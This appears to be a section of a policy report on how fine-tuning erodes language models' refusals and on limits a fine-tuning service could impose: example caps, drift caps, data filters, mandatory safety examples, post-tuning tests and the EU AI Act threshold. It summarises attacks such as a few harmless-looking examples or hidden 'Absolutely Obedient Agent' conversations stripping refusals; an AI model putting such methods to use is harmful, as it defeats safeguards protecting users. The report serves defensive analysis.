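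Each curve describes one model on one safety test. Two tests can give opposite results on whether fine-tuning made a model safer, so the same data could have a benchmark dose on one test and none on the other. EFSA recommends calculating a separate benchmark dose for every relevant outcome. The simplest choice is then to use the outcome whose benchmark dose has the smallest lower bound, though EFSA allows for judgement when that bound comes from poor data.

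Extrapolating from small models to large ones is riskier still. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) studies how the effort needed to correct a safety problem grows with model size. Correcting a problem is the reverse of eroding safety, but one of the paper's mathematical results applies to both. If a quantity is the sum of several power laws with positive weights, its slope on a log-log plot can only stay the same or increase, because the fastest-growing term eventually dominates. When the slope increases, a single power law fitted to small models will underestimate the quantity for large ones.

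A power law fitted over a narrow range can fail far outside it. For example, the sum x^0.5 + 0.01x^1.5 looks like a power law with an exponent of about 0.54 between x = 1 and x = 10. Extending that law to x = 10,000 predicts about 142, but the curve bends upward and the true value is 10,100. Canale found signs of such a bend in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The computation needed to correct risky stated attitudes grew with an exponent of 0.48 overall, but the local exponent rose towards 1 among the larger models. A safety curve fitted only to models of 1 to 13 billion parameters could miss a similar bend, so it would need checking against at least a few runs on a much larger model.

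## What limits a fine-tuning service could set

Nobody has published a dose-response curve that a provider could use to set a safe limit on the amount of ordinary data. For now, a provider that wants to limit alignment erosion has to choose among rules with less evidence behind them, some of which commercial services already use.

### What the services allow in late 2026

OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning business while Google expands in it. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027. On January 14, 2027, the company will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including all versions that customers have tuned. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, plans to run tuned copies of GPT-4o until March 31, 2027. Google made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November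 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from several developers. AWS's *Prepare data for fine-tuning your models* lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Llama models with up to 90 billion parameters, among others. AWS also lets customers fine-tune its own Nova models.

Fine-tuning services set low minimums for the amount of training data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. AWS's *Preparing data for fine-tuning Understanding models*, from 2025, gives a range of 8 to 20,000 examples for two Nova models and 100 to 10,000 for Llama 3.2, though AWS can raise the Llama maximum on request. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. For Gemini 2.5, Google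 Cloud accepted up to 10 million text examples in a file of at most 1 GB.

Customers also control much of the training. OpenAI lets them set the number of epochs, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate, and Google lets them set the number of epochs and the adapter size. AWS limits Nova customers to between one and five epochs and to learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.0001, according to the 2025 edition of its *Selecting hyperparameters*.

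OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. The test covers 13 categories, such as violence, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the pass marks. Google offers an automatic evaluation with some of its tuning jobs, but customers choose whether to run it.

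### A cap on examples or steps

A cap on the number of examples is easy to enforce and for customers to understand, but it can't stop someone who wants to do damage. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues reported in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that ten harmless-looking examples can be enough to weaken refusals when someone chooses them for that purpose. Ten is the fewest OpenAI accepts, so no cap there could have excluded a file of that size.

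A cap on the number of examples might still protect customers who mean no harm. In Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs, a limit somewhere between 100 and 5,000 Alpaca examples would have prevented much of Llama's loss of safety. It would have made little difference to Qwen, whose safety barely changed. Under full fine-tuning, the damage to both models would have occurred before they reached the limit.

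The provider would therefore need a benchmark dose for each model and training method. It would also have to base the limit on the most damaging kind of data that honest customers are likely to upload. In the invented example of two kinds of data, that lowers the limit from 893 examples to 4.

How much a cap would hurt honest customers depends on what they want. OpenAI sees improvements with 50 to 100 examples, so a firm that only wants a house style might not notice a cap of 893 examples. But the seven tasks in *DataRx*, which include maths, medical questions and translation, used between 6,861 and 10,240 examples each, so that cap would have discarded roughly nine tenths of every file.

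Customers can also spread their data over several jobs. OpenAI accepts an already tuned model as the starting point for another job, and Google sells "continuous tuning". A service would therefore have to cap the running total for each model and every model tuned from it, rather than the data in each job. Guo, Wu and Yiu's experiment with five domains supports this, since the whole series did more damage than any single domain.

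Limiting the settings as well as the file would make more sense, because the same examples can move the weights much further under some settings than others. Under the Nova limits, going from the default settings (two epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001) to the maximum ones (five epochs at 0.0001) multiplies Λ, the rough ceiling on how far the weights can move, by 25. At a fixed batch size, Λ is 1.25 million times larger for the largest permitted run than for the smallest. A provider could cap Λ and let customers choose their own mix of examples, epochs and learning rate within that cap.

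Such a limit could also lower accuracy, because higher learning rates usually gave better accuracy in *DataRx*. And two runs with the same Λ can still have very different effects, as ORCA and Dolly did on Llama 2.

### A cap on drift

A service holds both the original model and the tuned one, so it can measure how far the tuned model has moved from the original and stop the training at a set distance. Nobody has to read or classify the customer's data. However, it is hard to choose a distance that relates to refusals.

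Limiting how far fine-tuning moves the model's weights would work poorly, because a small change in a harmful direction can remove the model's refusals even when a larger random change would leave its behaviour the same. KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the customer's task, is a better predictor of general forgetting. However, it measures how much the model's behaviour on that task has changed, and the customer is paying for that change. A cap on it would most restrict customers whose task the original model does badly.

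The provider could instead compute the KL divergence on a fixed list of harmful requests. Suppose that the original model refuses a request with a probability of 99% and the tuned model with a probability of 90%. Counting refusal and compliance as the only two outcomes, the divergence is

$$0.99\,\log\frac{0.99}{0.90} + 0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{0.10} \approx 0.07$$

At that point the tuned model would still usually refuse, so the cap could work as an early warning. But KL divergence compares the probabilities of words, so it can rise when only the wording of refusals changes. Suppose a bank trains its model to open refusals with "Sorry" instead of "I". If the probability of "I" falls from 99% to 1% and that of "Sorry" rises from 1% to 99%, the divergence over the first word is about 4.5, although the bank's model refuses as often as before. A cap of 0.1 would block the bank's model but allow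 the one that had begun to comply.

Restricting drift in particular directions avoids some of this. Du and colleagues' mild penalty on drift along the refusal direction preserved more safety without hurting task performance. SafeLoRA had mixed results and sometimes lowered accuracy by several points.

OpenAI's preference tuning already includes a related penalty. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, a reference page for developers, describes a setting called beta that controls how heavily training penalises distance from a reference model. The customer chooses beta; the company could have imposed a minimum, but nobody has published evidence of how high it would need to be for refusals to survive. For now, a cap on drift is better suited to flagging a run for closer testing than to rejecting it.

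### A filter on risky examples

Content filters can remove openly harmful examples, which is worth doing because just a few can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Filters based on gradients or activations can also find examples that look harmless but weaken safety training. Hu and colleagues' filter prevented nearly all the damage from "Absolutely Obedient Agent" conversations hidden among dialogue summaries.

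Filtering has worked less well on ordinary files. Most of the successful jailbreaks still worked on the small models trained on SafeTulu, the filtered version of Tulu 3. *DataShield*'s filter prevented only about half of the safety loss from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on Dolly.

Both of those filters removed the riskiest fifth of the data. That is reasonable for a researcher cleaning one big dataset, but it fits a service poorly. A customer who uploads 1,000 safe invoices would lose 200 of them, while a customer whose file is mostly damaging examples would keep most of those examples. A service needs an absolute risk score above which it rejects an example, and it needs to know how often that cutoff misclassifies examples across many customers' files. Neither experiment provides this.

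Some honest customers would lose the examples they most need. For example, a poisons helpline whose model keeps refusing questions about overdoses might collect several hundred of these questions, add answers from its pharmacists and upload the file. Harmless requests that the model used to refuse are the kind of data that did the most damage in Wang, Hu and colleagues' experiments, so an accurate filter might well remove them. The service would then protect the model's other refusals but leave the helpline's problem unfixed.

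The service would also need to test the filter on every model it offers, because for Llama 3.1 the gradient score picked examples that were less damaging than random ones. Hu and colleagues' score took about as much compute as an epoch of training. A service could afford that, but it would add noticeably to the price of a short run.

### Compulsory safety examples

A service could mix harmful requests paired with refusals into every customer's file, whatever it contains, instead of removing examples. *DataRx*, published in August 2026, tests this with one safety example for every 100 customer examples and proposes a way to choose the safety examples.

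The idea is that a refusal teaches the model little if it already refuses that request. In a rough first test, the researchers divided harmful requests from Aegis, a public safety dataset, into those that a model already refused and those that it answered unsafely. They gave every request the same one-sentence refusal as its training answer. Training on the requests answered unsafely left all three of their models safer than training on those already refused.

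Their full method turns the distinction into a score. Like LARF, it compares an example's activations with the average for refusals (r) and the average for harmful answers (c), but it uses every layer instead of one. For any request and answer d, with activation h, the refusal score is

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_l(d),\, r_l\big) - \cos\big(h_l(d),\, c_l\big)\Big]$$

where L is the number of layers. The value of a safety example is its own refusal score minus the score of the answer that the model gives to the same request before training. If the example's refusal scores 0.30 and the model's own answer scores 0.28, the example is worth only 0.02. If the model complies and its answer scores −0.20, the example is worth 0.50.

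The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on each of the seven tasks, using LoRA for one epoch at a high learning rate of 0.0002. They took the safety examples from either BeaverTails or Aegis. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged, averaged over the seven tasks and three test sets.

| Model | No safety examples | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected |
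|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.24 | 59.23 | 13.70 | 7.50 | 4.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.06 | 50.08 | 12.29 | 13.77 | 4.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.75 | 88.31 | 62.43 | 37.77 | 29.96 |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe and nearly tripled Llama's harmfulness rate. This is the most important result for a provider, because a rule that required 1% safety data without controlling its quality could do more harm than having no rule. The researchers blame noisy examples in BeaverTails. Choosing the longest answers, even from Aegis, raised the rate above 50% for every model.

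The scoring method helps less than the comparison with random BeaverTails examples suggests. *DataRx* selects only from harmful requests paired with refusals, so part of its advantage comes from leaving out bad answers. A simpler method in the same study also keeps only refusals, then samples evenly from each category of harm. With Aegis, it gave rates of 6.04% for Llama, 5.65% for Qwen and 32.90% for Mistral, all within three points of *DataRx*. But with BeaverTails, it gave Llama a rate of 27.89%, worse than adding no safety examples. So the scoring matters most if the provider has only a poor dataset, and a provider that wrote its own safety examples might hardly need it.

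The rate also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the selected Aegis examples, Llama's rate was at most 1.23% after training on maths, medical questions or commonsense reasoning. After training on code it was 15.00%, down from 28.48% without safety examples, and after training on translation it was 10.58%, down from 13.96%. Nobody knows why the rate stayed higher for these two tasks. A provider that tested its safety examples only with maths training would greatly overestimate how well they work for code or translation.

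This rule would hurt customers mainly through wrong refusals. When the researchers varied the share of safety data in GSM8K training, the safer models generally refused more harmless requests. The researchers also reported that accuracy usually changed by no more than about two points, though Mistral lost 3.2 points on GSM8K with the selected BeaverTails examples. The accuracy figures need checking because those for Llama and Qwen are identical on six of the seven tasks whether the selected examples came from BeaverTails or Aegis, which looks like a copying error.

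Increasing the share of safety examples doesn't reliably make models safer. More BeaverTails data made the models less safe, and more Aegis data sometimes did too, perhaps because the models overfitted to a few kinds of request. Qi and colleagues had already found no visible benefit from giving GPT-3.5 more than 250 refusal examples. A provider might gain more by moving the safety examples to the end of training, since Guo and colleagues restored refusals by training on 10 to 50 safety examples after the customer's data. *DataRx* didn't test that order or files designed to weaken the model's safety.

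### A safety test after tuning

A test of the finished model is the only one of the five limits that measures the harm itself. It works without the provider knowing whether the damage came from the number of examples, their content or the learning rate. It also takes little computation. Generating an answer takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. Testing the model on 520 harmful requests, with 350 tokens for each request and its answer, therefore takes about a quarter of the computation needed to train it on 100 examples of 500 tokens for five epochs, not counting the judge.

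A safety test can miss failures outside the languages and topics it covers. An English test would have missed the rise in harmful Korean answers that Nikkumbh and colleagues measured, and general safety questions did not reveal the privacy failures that Bakman and colleagues found. Small tests can also miss rare failures. If a tuned model complies with 5% of the requests in some category, there is a 21% chance that it will refuse all 30 requests in a random sample from that category.

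Separate pass marks create the opposite problem. Suppose that a tuned model is as safe as the original, and that each of 13 category tests has a 5% chance of failing it by bad luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that it fails at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 0.49$$

The provider would block the models of almost half of its harmless customers. If it reduced the error rate in each category to 1%, it would still block 12% of them. It can lower these rates by testing with more requests, or by retesting a failed category with new requests before blocking anyone.

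Judges can also systematically reject honest customers' models. OpenAI and Google both list classification as a main use for fine-tuning, and classification data often has answers of a single word or letter. Models trained on such data may respond to a harmful request with "B", which Llama Guard 3 frequently labelled unsafe in the National Research Council study. A service that used this judge without checking whether answers are coherent would block many classifiers that give no dangerous help.

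A customer whose model fails the safety test has already paid for the training, so the service should offer an earlier copy if one passes. OpenAI saves a copy at the end of each of the last three epochs. If it tested all three, some customers could use an earlier, safer one. The test should also compare the tuned model with the original, since a fixed limit of 10% unsafe responses would still pass a model whose rate had risen from 1% to 9%.

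Of the five, the test is the one a provider could justify requiring on present evidence. Using a moderate learning rate and ending training with a small set of good safety examples would probably reduce the number of models that fail it. Filters and measures of drift could help identify which runs to test for longer.

### The European Union's threshold

The European Commission has set a numerical threshold for fine-tuning, but for a different purpose. The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the market. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification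 that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

Ordinary fine-tuning is nowhere near this. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For 100 examples of 500 tokens, five epochs and a model with 8 billion parameters, that is

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (100\times500\times5) = 1.2\times10^{16}$$

Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The fine-tuning run is 20 million times smaller. LoRA would widen the gap because it skips some of the calculations.

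The number of parameters appears on both sides and cancels out, so for full fine-tuning the rule depends only on the number of tokens. To reach the threshold for this model, the customer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, or 2 billion examples of 500 tokens each for five epochs. The 1 GB file that Google accepted for Gemini 2.5 holds about 250 million tokens at four characters per token, so five epochs on it would reach only one four-thousandth of the threshold.

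If modifiers can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, they use a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original counts as a model with systemic risk. The lower figure is almost 3 million times the computation used in the 100-example run.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It chose the threshold to decide who must document training data, publish a summary of it and respect copyright, and, for the most capable models, who must assess systemic risks. Computation is a sensible basis for some of these duties, because a very large run probably uses a lot of new data. But the amount of computation doesn't show whether a model will still refuse harmful requests, since 25 update steps can remove refusals. The threshold doesn't imply that the Commission considers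 smaller runs safe.

In a footnote to its guidelines, the Commission leaves open who counts as the modifier when a customer tunes a model through an API, and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. The service usually keeps the weights. If the Commission treated the service as the modifier, the tuned copies would presumably belong to the original model's life cycle, during which the provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing those risks. That would be a much stronger legal reason than the one-third rule to test tuned models.

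The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will follow them in enforcement. Its powers to enforce providers' duties, including with fines, began on August 2, 2026.

### People who hold the weights

The limits a fine-tuning service sets don't bind someone who has the model's weights. AWS could refuse to tune Llama 3.1 8B on a risky file, but the customer could download the same model from Meta and train it on a rented computer, with any learning rate and no test at the end. For open models, a service's limits can prevent accidents among customers who would rather not run their own training, but they can do little about deliberate misuse.

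The provider of a closed model such as Gemini or Claude 3 Haiku controls the only legitimate way to fine-tune it, so the provider's limits apply to both careless and malicious customers. These providers are therefore in the best position to enforce a limit on the amount of fine-tuning data, but the experiments that would help them choose one have mostly used open models.
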